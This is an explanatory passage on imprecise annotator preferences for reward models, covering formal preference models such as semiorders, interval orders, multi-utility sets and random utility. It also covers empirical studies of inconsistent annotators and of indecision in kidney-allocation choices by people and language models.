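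Thoma distinguishes two ways of making preferences precise. The person might refine her underlying desires, in which case her interests become precise as well. Or she might settle arbitrarily on a consistent ranking so that she can act, while her desires stay as imprecise as before. In the second case, her welfare can remain indeterminate even though her preferences are perfectly consistent. An annotator who follows a detailed rulebook could likewise make complete and transitive choices without having a more definite view of what is helpful.

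An analyst who makes someone else's preferences precise can bring in their own values. Thoma notes that classic discussions of "nudging", or steering people's choices by how one presents the options, tend to presume that shoppers really prefer the healthier food. But a shopper's attitudes may be compatible with either choice. Even if there are good reasons to favour health, an analyst who does so is no longer just deferring to the shopper.

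The same problem arises when a developer idealises annotators' preferences, wanting the reward model to reflect what they would choose with more time, better information and no inconsistencies. If an annotator misread a reply, correcting the error brings the data closer to her view. But if she has no exact rate for trading warmth against information, several idealised versions of her are equally faithful, and they rank A and B differently. If the developer picks the version that favours information, the reward model learns the developer's priority, which is recorded as the annotator's.

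An epistemicist could object that each annotator has one true ranking, even if her hesitation hides it. Thoma accepts that someone with independent grounds for believing in such an "inner rational agent" would not commit the fallacy. But she finds the idea implausible, and the fact that people ought to be consistent is not evidence for it.

She sees two options for economists. They can use a measure that leaves some rankings open, such as the one Bernheim and Rangel proposed in 2009, which does so when a person's choices vary with context and no clear mistake explains the variation. Or they can admit that they are measuring something other than the person's own interests, and defend the added values openly, under democratic control. A developer who idealises annotators has the same two options, but the first requires a method that can represent an open ranking.

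## Formal models of imprecise preference

A method that leaves some pairs of options unranked can't give each option a single number. Economists and psychologists have developed several alternatives since the 1950s. Each allows some patterns of undecided comparisons and excludes others. One worked example shows where most of them fail.

Suppose an annotator scores the two replies to the bereaved user out of ten for warmth and for information. The warm reply, A, gets (8, 3), and the informative reply, B, gets (3, 8). She thinks of helpfulness as a weighted average of the two qualities but has no exact weight in mind. Any weight w on warmth from 0.4 to 0.6 seems acceptable to her, with the remaining 1 − w on information. A's overall score is then 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w, and B's is 3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w.

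Three improved replies complete the example. A+ adds a helpline number to A, which raises warmth and information by 0.5 each. A++ also offers to draft a message to relatives, and scores 0.9 higher than A on both qualities. B+ scores 0.5 higher than B on both.

| Reply | Warmth and information | Score at weight 0.4 | Score at weight 0.5 | Score at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 3) | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
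| A+ | (8.5, 3.5) | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| A++ | (8.9, 3.9) | 5.9 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| B | (3, 8) | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| B+ | (3.5, 8.5) | 6.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

One reply is determinately better than another if it scores higher at every acceptable weight. A+ is determinately better than A, A++ than A+, and B+ than B. But every comparison between a version of A and a version of B is undecided, because the version of B scores higher at a weight of 0.4 and the version of A scores higher at 0.6.

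How much A must improve to become determinately better than B depends on how imprecise the annotator's weight is. Here, A needs more than one extra point on each quality. If her weight were exactly 0.5, any improvement would be enough. If she accepted every weight from 0 to 1, A would need more than five extra points on each.

### One score and a threshold

Ordinary utility theory makes indifference transitive, which requires people to notice arbitrarily small differences in value. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, developed a theory without this requirement. His example has the same structure as Thoma's series of flats. A person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Between these two cups is a series that brings the total to 401, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the last, and the person can't taste the difference between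 neighbouring cups.

Luce's model, the semiorder, gives each option x a score u(x) and adds a fixed threshold δ (delta). The rule is:

prefer x to y if u(x) − u(y) > δ

If neither option leads by more than δ, the comparison is undecided. When δ is zero, the model becomes an ordinary complete ranking. Jamison and Lau (1973) point out in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice* that an ordinary ranking implies an almost perfect ability to tell options apart, whereas a semiorder allows for imperfect discrimination between close options.

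A semiorder can represent the three judgements in the small-improvement argument, which involves only one improvement. If the threshold δ is 1 and the scores are 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1.1 for A+, then A+ beats A by more than the threshold, while B is within the threshold of both.

No choice of scores and threshold δ can represent three ranked replies, A, A+ and A++, that are all undecided against a fourth, B. A reply can be undecided against B only if its score is within δ of B's, so all three scores must lie in a band 2δ wide. But A+ must score more than δ above A, and A++ more than δ above A+, so A and A++ are more than 2δ apart and can't both be in the band.

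The semiorder represents hesitation as a failure to notice a difference. This fits the coffee drinker but not the annotator. She can easily tell A from B but has no exact rate for trading warmth against information, and she can notice improvements much smaller than the range over which she hesitates.

### A score range for each option

Peter Fishburn's interval order, the subject of *Intransitive indifference with unequal indifference intervals*, drops the assumption that every option has the same margin. Each option has a range of scores, from low(x) to high(x), and the rule is:

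prefer x to y if low(x) > high(y)

If two ranges overlap, the comparison is undecided. A semiorder is the special case in which all the ranges have the same length.

Ranges of unequal width solve the problem of the three ranked replies. If A has the range 1 to 2, A+ 3 to 4, A++ 5 to 6, and B 0 to 7, then the three versions of A are in the right order and B overlaps with all of them. These ranges would naturally describe an annotator who finds B much harder to assess than A, perhaps because B concerns paperwork she has never dealt with.

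Adding B+ makes the interval order fail too, as the following steps show:

1. The annotator prefers A+ to A, so high(A) < low(A+).
2. She does not prefer A+ to B, so low(A+) ≤ high(B).
3. She prefers B+ to B, so high(B) < low(B+).
4. She does not prefer B+ to A, so low(B+) ≤ high(A).
5. Together, these steps put high(A) below itself, which is impossible.

An interval order can't represent two ranked pairs, such as A+ over A and B+ over B, when every comparison across the pairs is undecided. Neither can a semiorder, which is a kind of interval order. The Scott–Suppes theorem implies that a transitive strict preference over a finite set of options is a semiorder unless it contains this pattern or three ranked options that are all undecided against a fourth.

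In the table, A scores 5 to 6 and A+ scores 5.5 to 6.5, depending on the weight. A+ scores higher at every weight, but a model that used only these ranges would treat A+ as undecided against A because the ranges overlap. A can score 6 and A+ can score 5.5, but only at different weights. To preserve the ranking of A+ over A, a model has to record which scores occur at the same weight.

### A set of utilities that must agree

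A set of utility functions can represent imprecise preferences. Each function scores every option, and x is at least as good as y if every function scores x at least as high as y. If every function gives x and y equal scores, the two are equally good. If some functions score x higher and others score y higher, the comparison is undecided.

The example needs only two functions, which give warmth weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The difference in score between any two replies is linear in the weight, so a reply that scores higher at both weights also scores higher at every weight in between. Both functions rank A++ above A+, A+ above A, and B+ above B, but they disagree on every comparison between a version of A and a version of B. The set therefore allows both patterns that the other models could not accommodate.

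In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that does not require people to be able to compare every pair of alternatives. He thought that this requirement, called completeness, was unlike the other axioms in being "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) starts from this remark. One of Aumann's theorems was false as first stated. In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) showed that it holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference, or under a stronger version of the assumption that rules out infinitely large differences in value.

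Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, later derived the set of utilities from axioms about lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome. They dropped completeness but kept the other standard axioms, including transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence means that someone who prefers lottery p to lottery q must also prefer an even chance of p or r to an even chance of q or r, for any lottery r. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference. Under these axioms there is a set of utility functions such that a person weakly prefers p to q exactly when every function gives p at least as high an expected utility. The set is unique in a defined sense, though different sets can represent the same preferences. For instance, adding the function with a weight of 0.5 to the two functions above changes no preference, because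 it is their average.

*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) extends this kind of result to a wider family of cases. Lotteries matter for chatbots because a language model samples its replies at random. Suppose a third reply, M, is a compromise that scores (5.4, 5.4), and therefore 5.4 at every weight. Its comparisons with A and B are both undecided. A chatbot that gives A half the time and B half the time has an expected score of 5.5 at every weight, because whatever A gains from a change in the weight, B loses. The mixture is therefore determinately better than M, even though neither A nor B is.

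On the vagueness account, each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is a sharpening of "more helpful". An epistemicist could use the same set to list the weights that might be correct, and a defender of incomparability could use it to say that neither reply is better unless all the functions agree. The mathematics is the same in each case, so a good fit to the data does not show which account is correct.

One limitation of the approach is that it draws an exact boundary between undecided and determinate comparisons. With 0.99 added to both scores, the comparison between A and B is still undecided, but with 1.01 added, A is determinately better. An annotator with no exact weight is unlikely to have an exact range of weights either, so the model moves some of the false precision from the weight to the endpoints of the range.

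Representing preferences with a set of expected utility functions assumes that people detect small differences. Suppose someone notices a difference in expected value only if it exceeds 1 point, and lottery p beats lottery q by 1.1 points. If she instead has a half chance of playing p or a half chance of playing q, with the same alternative otherwise, the gap shrinks to 0.55 points and she no longer notices it. Her preferences then violate independence, so no set of expected utility functions can represent them, but a semiorder can. A set of utility functions also cannot represent the cycle in Thoma's flat-hunting example, because any preference on which all the functions agree is transitive.

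Leaving lotteries aside, a large enough set of utility functions can represent any transitive strict preference over finitely many options, but the functions may have no natural meaning. Drago and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the developer knows in advance how many objectives there are (for a self-driving car, these might include speed and safety). They count one option as clearly better only if it is better on every objective, and build a version of the Bradley–Terry model on this basis. Finding the smallest number of objectives from the comparisons is computationally hard in general. Even deciding whether three are enough is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for every large set of options.

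Finally, a set of utilities treats all undecided comparisons alike. A++ scores only 0.1 below B at a weight of 0.4 and scores above B at almost every other weight, but this pair falls in the same category as A and B, each of which scores higher over half the range of weights.

### Degrees of preference

A fuzzy preference relation can record the difference by giving each ordered pair of options a number between 0 and 1, the degree to which the first is better than the second. In the example, a simple measure is the share of the acceptable range of w over which the first reply scores higher. A+ scores higher than B when 3.5 + 5w > 8 − 5w, or w > 0.45, which covers three-quarters of the range from 0.4 to 0.6.

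| Comparison | Weights on warmth at which the first reply wins | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | Above 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A+ over B | Above 0.45 | 0.75 |
| A++ over B | Above 0.41 | 0.95 |
| A+ over A | All | 1 |

These degrees fit the intuition that A should compare better with B as A improves. They also require more precision from the annotator than the range does. Someone who can't say whether warmth should get 45% or 55% of the weight may have no reason to call A+ better to degree 0.75 rather than 0.7.

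The degrees also depend on how we measure the range. Suppose we use the ratio of the weight on warmth to the weight on information, which runs from 0.67 to 1.5. A beats B when the ratio is above 1, which is 60% of the range. If we invert the ratio, B wins over 60% of the range instead. The degree to which A is better can therefore be 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the measure, even though the annotator's attitudes are the same.

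Combining degrees of truth causes another difficulty. Standard fuzzy logic gives "P and Q" the lower of the two statements' degrees. If "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" each have degree 0.5, their conjunction also gets 0.5, although it is false at every weight. With a set of sharpenings, one avoids this result by evaluating the whole conjunction at each weight.

A degree of 0.5 may also leave unclear what kind of hesitation it measures. If researchers define the degrees so that the two directions always add up to 1, two identical replies must get 0.5 each way, and so must A and B. Researchers can separate these cases by measuring "at least as good as" instead, because two identical replies then get 1 in both directions, while A and B still get 0.5. But a forced choice has one winner, so choice frequencies always add up to 1 and can't separate the two cases.

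### How behaviour could separate indifference from indecision

Eliaz and Ok use choices that involve other options to distinguish indifference from indecisiveness. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) set out the idea in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*. If someone is indifferent between x and y, she should rank any other option above y if she ranks it above x, and below y if she ranks it below x. If she has no strict preference between x and y but treats them differently against some third option, she is indecisive.

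A and B fail the test for indifference because the annotator prefers A+ to A but not to B. A and a reworded copy of A with the same warmth and information would pass.

The approach requires a weaker standard of consistent choice. Suppose researchers offer the annotator the same sets of replies repeatedly and record which ones she ever chooses. She sometimes chooses A and sometimes B when offered those two, and does the same with A+ and B. She always chooses A+ over A. When offered all three, she sometimes chooses A+ and sometimes B, but never A.

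These choices violate the usual consistency rule, the weak axiom of revealed preference. She has chosen A when B was available, and she is willing to choose B from the set of three, so the rule requires her to be willing to choose A from that set too. Eliaz and Ok replace it with the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority, which requires this only if, for each reply she chooses from the set, she has at some time chosen A when that reply was available. She has never chosen A when A+ was available, so she may reject A.

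The test depends on which third options researchers include. If the data contain only A, B and a useless reply that loses to both, the annotator will appear indifferent between A and B, because both beat the third reply. Researchers need small improvements such as A+ to detect indecision, and ordinary preference datasets contain them only by chance.

The result is also partly a matter of convention. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) clarifies that requiring two options to be labelled indifferent exactly when they compare the same way with every other option does not further restrict the choices themselves. A critic could therefore accept the same choices but distinguish indifference from indecision differently. Researchers have tried to identify both in the laboratory, a task that *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes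 as challenging.

Mistakes are a bigger problem for the test. Ok and Tserenjigmid apply it to choices that vary at random by considering only whether a person ever chooses an option, however rarely. In one of their examples, someone chooses x over y 99% of the time. By this test, she has no strict preference, although they think it more plausible that she prefers x and occasionally chooses y by mistake or because her mood changes. Similarly, if an annotator misclicked once on A when A+ was available, the test would no longer show a preference for A+. They regard the test as necessary but not sufficient for attributing random choices to indifference or indecision.

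In the Bradley–Terry model, every option has some chance of winning as long as scores are finite, so no pair counts as a strict preference. The test then classes every pair as indifferent, even if one option beats the other 999 times in 1,000. To use the test on ordinary preference data, researchers would have to choose a cut-off, such as 95%, above which they treat a preference as strict.

### Random utility and forced choices

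The remaining approach makes choice probabilistic. A random utility model consists of several utility functions and a probability for each. For each choice, the person draws one function at random and picks the option it ranks highest, so the probability of choosing x is the total probability of the functions that rank x highest.

Suppose that each time the annotator in the example compares two replies, her weight on warmth is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. She then chooses A over B half the time, A+ over B 75% of the time, A++ over B 95% of the time and A+ over A every time. These numbers are the same as the fuzzy degrees in the table, but here they are predicted frequencies of her choices.

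At least three different situations could produce these choices:

- The annotator has an exact weight at every moment, and it shifts with her mood.
- She never has an exact weight. When the form forces her to choose, she settles on an acceptable weight at random and applies it.
- A large group of annotators each have a firm and exact weight, and these weights are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6.

In the second case, the weights are sharpenings of a vague preference, whereas in the first and third, each weight is somebody's actual preference, at least for a moment. The calculation is the same in all three cases because it uses only the weights and how often each applies. Asking the same person a question repeatedly can identify the third case but can't separate the first two, because in both the person's answers change at the same rate.

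A set of sharpenings by itself implies that the annotator will choose A+ over A, but it includes no probabilities, so it does not predict how often she will choose A over B. When undecided, she might toss a coin or always pick the reply on the left. Random utility models predict this frequency by adding an assumption about how people resolve their indecision. The two models agree where choices are unanimous. Ok and Tserenjigmid show that a person always chooses x over y exactly when every function in the random utility model ranks x higher.

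Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that an observer who assumes annotators have complete preferences will see reversals in their choices as a defect. They prove that a person forced to choose between options that are incomparable to her will appear only boundedly rational, since she may choose at random and later reverse her choice. Her choices can also violate negative transitivity, the principle that if she does not prefer A+ to B, and does not prefer B to A, then she does not prefer A+ to A. An annotator who prefers A+ to A but finds B incomparable to both violates this principle without making any mistake.

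The Bradley–Terry model is itself a random utility model, but it can't reproduce the frequencies in the example. If the annotator splits evenly between A and B, the two have equal scores. If she chooses A+ over B 75% of the time, A+ scores 1.10 more than B and therefore 1.10 more than A, so the model predicts that she will choose A+ over A only 75% of the time, when in fact she always does. The Bradley–Terry model in effect adds separate random errors to the two replies' scores, whereas a shift in the annotator's weight moves the scores of A and A+ together.

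Separate errors can also look like a threshold. In one of Ok and Tserenjigmid's examples, three options have fixed scores of 1, 2 and 3, and every judgement randomly adds or subtracts 0.7 from each score. Someone who judges this way chooses the option worth 1 over the option worth 2 a quarter of the time, when the first score goes up and the second goes down, but never chooses it over the option worth 3. Her choices look like those of a semiorder with a threshold of 1.4, the largest difference the errors can overcome, even though she has a complete ranking of the options and is only imprecise in applying it.

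Economists have also added a threshold to the Bradley–Terry rule. In the threshold Luce model, a person first eliminates any option whose strength is too far below that of the strongest, then chooses among the rest with probabilities proportional to their strengths. Suppose she eliminates options with less than a third of the greatest strength. Given two options, she chooses the stronger one every time if the weaker one is eliminated, and at most 75% of the time otherwise. The model therefore allows some settled preferences, but it also predicts that she never chooses the stronger option at a rate between 75% and 100%, which researchers could check.

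Choices from three options can reveal more than choices from two. The compromise reply M scores 5.4 at every weight. It beats A when the weight on warmth is below 0.48 and beats B when the weight is above 0.52, so an annotator who draws her weight at random chooses M 40% of the time in either pair. But she never chooses M when she sees all three replies, because at every weight either A or B scores at least 5.5. An annotator who instead picks arbitrarily among the replies that no other reply determinately beats might well choose M. Ok and Tserenjigmid use an example with the same structure to show that random utility does not always match maximising an incomplete preference.

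This choice can show whether an annotator resolves indecision by picking a weight or by picking a reply. Pairwise comparisons alone can't, because an annotator who picks arbitrarily when undecided between two replies could also choose M 40% of the time against each of the others. But even this choice can't distinguish an annotator whose weight shifts from one who has no exact weight and settles on one at random, since neither would ever choose M.

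## Experiments on undecided and inconsistent judges

A single forced choice doesn't show whether the annotator was undecided. Researchers can learn more by asking the same person again, or by adding an option besides "A" and "B" and seeing who chooses it.

### Asking the same annotator again

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for pairs of ratings that the same annotator had given on similar prompts. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, they score prompts out of 100 for how harmful it would be to answer them. The researchers used a small language model to measure prompt similarity, and counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

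Neither percentage measures how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, the search matched prompts but not replies, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same prompt and the same reply. In nearly all the others, the annotator scored two different replies to the same prompt, which may have deserved different scores.

A robustness check in the paper's appendix raises the same doubt. It uses 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 24,138 (54.9%) were inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain why this pool is so much larger than the original 683. When they lowered the threshold to 0.60, they added 16,624 pairs with less similar prompts, of which 51.6% were inconsistent. If the measure mainly captured changes of mind, annotators should have been more consistent on the closer matches. They were slightly less consistent, which suggests that many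 of the inconsistencies come from the replies.

The PluriHarms figure counts some sensible judgments as inconsistent. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four pairs one prompt was meant to be worse than the other. For example, one prompt asked for a description of children tormenting a cat, and its partner asked for a more graphic version. An annotator who scored the more graphic version 20 points higher was judging sensibly, but her ratings count as inconsistent. By the appendix's definitions, 106 of the 240 inconsistent observations are of this kind.

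The remaining three pairs of prompts are better evidence, because the two prompts in each pair make the same request in different words. Annotators' two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. These larger gaps occurred 5.0% of the time for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but 24.2% of the time for two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator scored the two reactor requests 100 and 0. The average score was also 79.6 for one wording and 64.7 for the other, so annotators as a group found the second less alarming. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that others might disagree.

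All these results concern scores, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons. Suppose an annotator scores two replies 80 and 60 on Monday, and 55 and 35 on Friday. Both scores fell by 25 points, but she would choose the same reply on both days. Another annotator might give 51 and 49 on Monday, and 49 and 51 on Friday. Her scores count as consistent, but she would choose a different reply on Friday. These annotators could therefore reverse their choices more or less often than their scores changed.

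### Why the scores changed

To look for causes, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM data to 44 pairs of scores that the same annotator had given to the same reply, from the same chatbot, to the same prompt. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. They attributed the difference to non-attitudes in 25 pairs (57%), to constructed preferences in 14 (32%) and to mistakes such as careless reading in four. They judged that the remaining pair reflected a real but unsettled view about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

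The researchers selected these cases because the scores had changed, so the 57% is not an estimate of how many annotations overall are non-attitudes. They acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among ratings that stayed the same.

The type of content also largely determined the classification. All 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, went into the non-attitude category, as did seven of the eight factual ones. None of the 18 exchanges about opinions, values, or creative and other tasks did. Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that the categories capture real distinctions, but it is partly a product of their coding. Content type was one of their five coding criteria, and another was whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such content.

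Some of the cases have other plausible explanations. One annotator scored an accurate answer about burying a geocache 89 one time and 15 another. The researchers called this a non-attitude because nothing about the quality of the answer could explain the gap. But people prefer correct answers to wrong ones, so a slip seems at least as likely. The annotator who gave the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have thought it was fine each time but not known which number means "fine". If asked to compare two such greetings, she might have said without hesitation that they were equal.

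### Consistent annotators were stricter

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency changes which prompts a dataset labels as harmful. For this they used a broader measure. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator who had rated at least five prompts in a theme, they calculated:

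inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / expected variance of an equally large random set of her ratings

A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's ratings within a theme vary as much as ratings drawn at random from everything she rated. The average ratio was below 1. The half of annotators with the lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and her mean harm rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to be more permissive, so their inconsistency is not random error around a shared view.

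This measure doesn't use repeated questions, however. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and an annotator who distinguishes carefully between them will have a higher variance than one who rates them all alike.

The scale's upper limit could also produce part of the correlation. Two annotators might rank five prompts about weapons in the same order, with the more lenient one scoring them 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The stricter one would score each prompt 40 points higher, but the scale stops at 100, so she gives all five the maximum. Her variance within the theme is therefore zero, which makes her appear perfectly consistent. Dividing it by the variance of her other ratings still gives zero, as long as those ratings vary.

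To test the effect on labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with 50 as the cut-off. They report that filtering out the less consistent annotators flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, the counts are 17 prompts with only the more consistent half of annotators and 11 with only the less consistent half. The researchers do not explain how these counts lead to 18.6%.

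A vote among five people is unstable for any prompt that divides opinion, so some labels would probably also change if they came from a random half of the annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report that comparison, so it is hard to say how many of the 17 changes are due to consistency. The result also doesn't show that the new labels are better, since a consistent annotator can be consistently too strict. They did not retrain a reward model on the filtered data to see whether it would improve.

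### Could developers ignore the problem?

One objection is that these annotators were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies vary with wording and content, and that they persist among people who pass attention checks and do well on clear cases. This rules out annotators who ignore the task altogether, but some may still read carefully most of the time and skim the occasional reply.

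A large dataset averages out independent errors, but not errors caused by a shared reaction to wording. If most annotators find one description of a reactor attack less alarming than another, hiring more of them will only measure that reaction more precisely.

Developers could also use a more flexible statistical model, such as one that estimates each annotator's reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues object that a single noise model, even with extra parameters, treats different problems alike. A non-attitude contains no information about a person's values, while a constructed preference may still reveal what she cares about when a question is worded in a particular way. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, but a developer would first have to tell them apart, which the researchers did partly by judging the content.

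They suggest four checks for future datasets: repeating a question later, rewording it, swapping the order of the two responses, and comparing an annotator's answers to several questions about the same value. These checks catch different failures. For example, an annotator who always picks the response on the left will choose the same response when the question is repeated unchanged, but the other one when the order is swapped.

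The cheapest version repeats 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In the researchers' example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to identify only the least consistent annotators. An annotator who answers forced choices at random has about a 13% chance of matching her earlier answers on at least 13 of 20 repeats. Screening annotators by demographic, political or psychological traits wouldn't replace these checks, because those traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency.

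Developers sometimes save money by using active learning, which chooses each new pair based on the answers so far. Keswani and colleagues tested it on simulated judges of moral dilemmas. It remained more efficient than asking random questions when the judges' errors were concentrated on near-ties. When the judges' underlying weights varied, it helped only if the variation was small. When judges changed their approach drastically partway through and the cases had many features, it did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse. The simulations don't measure how often real annotators behave in these ways.

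### Letting people flip a coin

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2021) asked participants in the United States which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants knew each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. One group of 62 people could choose either patient or "flip a coin", while another group of 60 had to choose a patient. Both groups judged the same 15 pairs.

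The first group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%. If they did so because the patients seemed equal, we would expect undecided people to split evenly when forced to choose. Counting each coin answer as half a vote for each patient gives the more popular patient 77%, but that patient got 83% in the forced group. Leaving out the coin answers gives 89%, which doesn't match the forced group either.

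These figures suggest that undecided people tend to favour the more popular patient when forced to choose. If those who named a patient would have made the same choices in the forced group, about 71% of the coin answers must have become votes for the more popular patient. This estimate is rough because it compares different people. McElfresh and colleagues reject both ways of handling the coin answers at the 1% level, but their test overstates the certainty because it treats 15 answers from one person as independent.

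The results for individual pairs are more striking. The table shows two pairs where many people wanted the coin and two where few did.

| Pair | Coin allowed: more popular patient | Coin allowed: other patient | Coin allowed: coin | Forced: more popular patient | Forced: other patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 5 | 35 | 54 | 6 |
| 13 | 29 | 4 | 29 | 55 | 5 |
| 4 | 40 | 13 | 9 | 42 | 18 |
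| 11 | 41 | 12 | 9 | 43 | 17 |

For pair 10, most people wanted to flip a coin, yet 90% of the group forced to choose picked the same patient. For pair 4, few people wanted the coin, but the forced group was much more divided. People can therefore be very reluctant to choose even when most of them vote the same way, and a closer vote can come from people who have made up their minds and disagree.

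McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients in need of a kidney who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, participants overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but when they could flip a coin, most preferred to. They seem to have thought the difference was too small to decide who gets a kidney. They were not strictly indifferent, since one drink was enough to settle a forced choice, and no conflict between criteria made the patients incomparable.

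Choosing the coin can also express a firm moral view. Someone may believe that both patients deserve an equal chance, or may not want to be responsible for the outcome. Fairness doesn't require giving two chatbot replies an equal chance, so the 30% rate is weak evidence of how often annotators would decline to compare text.

### Which explanation fits?

In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues tested several explanations of why people choose to flip a coin. They collected 40 judgements from each of 132 people who could flip it and 132 who could not. They left out 26 people in the first group who never flipped it and fitted models to each remaining person's answers.

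Each model gives a patient a utility u, which is a weighted sum of the patient's features, and assigns a score to every answer. The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the answers. In the "small difference" model, choosing patient i over patient j scores u(i) − u(j), choosing j scores u(j) − u(i), and flipping a coin has a fixed score λ. If λ is 1 and the patients have equal utility, the probability of a coin flip is 58%. If one patient's utility is higher by 2, it is 27%.

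In the other models, the coin becomes attractive under different conditions. The researchers fitted each model to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half. The table shows the number of people whose answers each model predicted best.

| Model | When the person tends to be undecided | Coin allowed (106 people) | Forced choice (132 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | The patients are about equally good | 29 | 26 |
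| Large difference | One patient is much better | 11 | 31 |
| Both undesirable | Both patients fall below a standard | 8 | 1 |
| Both desirable | Both patients exceed a standard | 22 | 1 |
| Conflict | Neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 | 2 |
| Standard logit | No special account of indecision | 5 | 4 |
| Random answers | No relation to the patients | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | Learned from the data, without a stated reason | 30 | 61 |

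No single explanation fit everyone. Among people who could flip the coin, near-equality was the most successful of the five models, but it was the best fit for only 27%. For another 21%, the best fit was the model in which people hesitate because both patients seem deserving. That model was almost never the best fit in the forced group. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that people may reason this way only when they can decline to choose, or that the study's assumptions about forced choices are wrong.

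They assumed that an undecided person who must choose either consults her preferences again until she reaches an answer or picks a patient at random. The forced data contain no coin answers, so they provide only indirect evidence for a theory of indecision, through the pattern of choices. This may be why the "small difference" and "large difference" models fit the forced group equally well, even though they are based on opposite assumptions about when people hesitate.

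Both of these models beat the standard logit model, which for forced choices is the Bradley–Terry rule. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that models of indecision describe people better even when people cannot express indecision. Some of this advantage may come from how the models were scaled. The study restricted each weight in the utility function to between −1 and 1, which limits how firm a preference a model can represent. In the two difference models, the gap between the patients' scores is twice their difference in utility, so these models can represent firmer preferences within the same limits. In the forced group, both typically assigned a probability of about 62% to a person's actual choices. The logit model and the two desirability models, which lack the doubling, all assigned about 57% or 58%, regardless of their assumptions about indecision.

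The conflict model represents an extreme version of incomparability, so its poor result does not rule out milder versions. It predicts that people will hesitate unless one patient is better on every feature, as if they accepted any weighting of age, drinking and dependents. Someone who accepts only a narrow range of weights would be able to decide many of those pairs, and McElfresh and colleagues did not test a model of that kind. They also had no model for people with no opinion or too little information.

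### Language models rarely take the coin

Developers increasingly use language models to label comparisons, so it matters whether the models can recognise an undecided pair. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 14 of the pairs from McElfresh and colleagues' research. Each model went through the series 60 times.

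When the models had to choose a patient, they gave nearly the same answer every time. People picked the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers, while the models' rates ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It is somewhat unfair to compare disagreement among many people with variation in one system's repeated answers. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a deployed system also answers the same kind of question repeatedly, so its spread of answers is what users will encounter.

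The coin allows a fairer comparison, since an individual can choose it without disagreeing with anyone. All the models chose it significantly less often than people did, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most, was far below the human rate. The researchers then replaced the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The wording affected some models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare.

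A model could give the same answer 60 times in a row and still give the opposite answer when an irrelevant detail changed. When the researchers described the second patient first, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in 36% of the pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed none in that test, but it changed 43% when the researchers reordered the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed none in either test. Nearly all the reversals involved patients with different numbers of dependents.

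Adding a "cannot decide" button may therefore accomplish little for AI-written labels. If a model almost never uses it, pairs that would make many people hesitate will enter the training data as firm preferences. Repeating the same question to the model won't reveal the problem, so developers need to vary the order and wording. The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and kidney allocation differs greatly from judging chatbot replies, so newer models might behave differently when labelling text.

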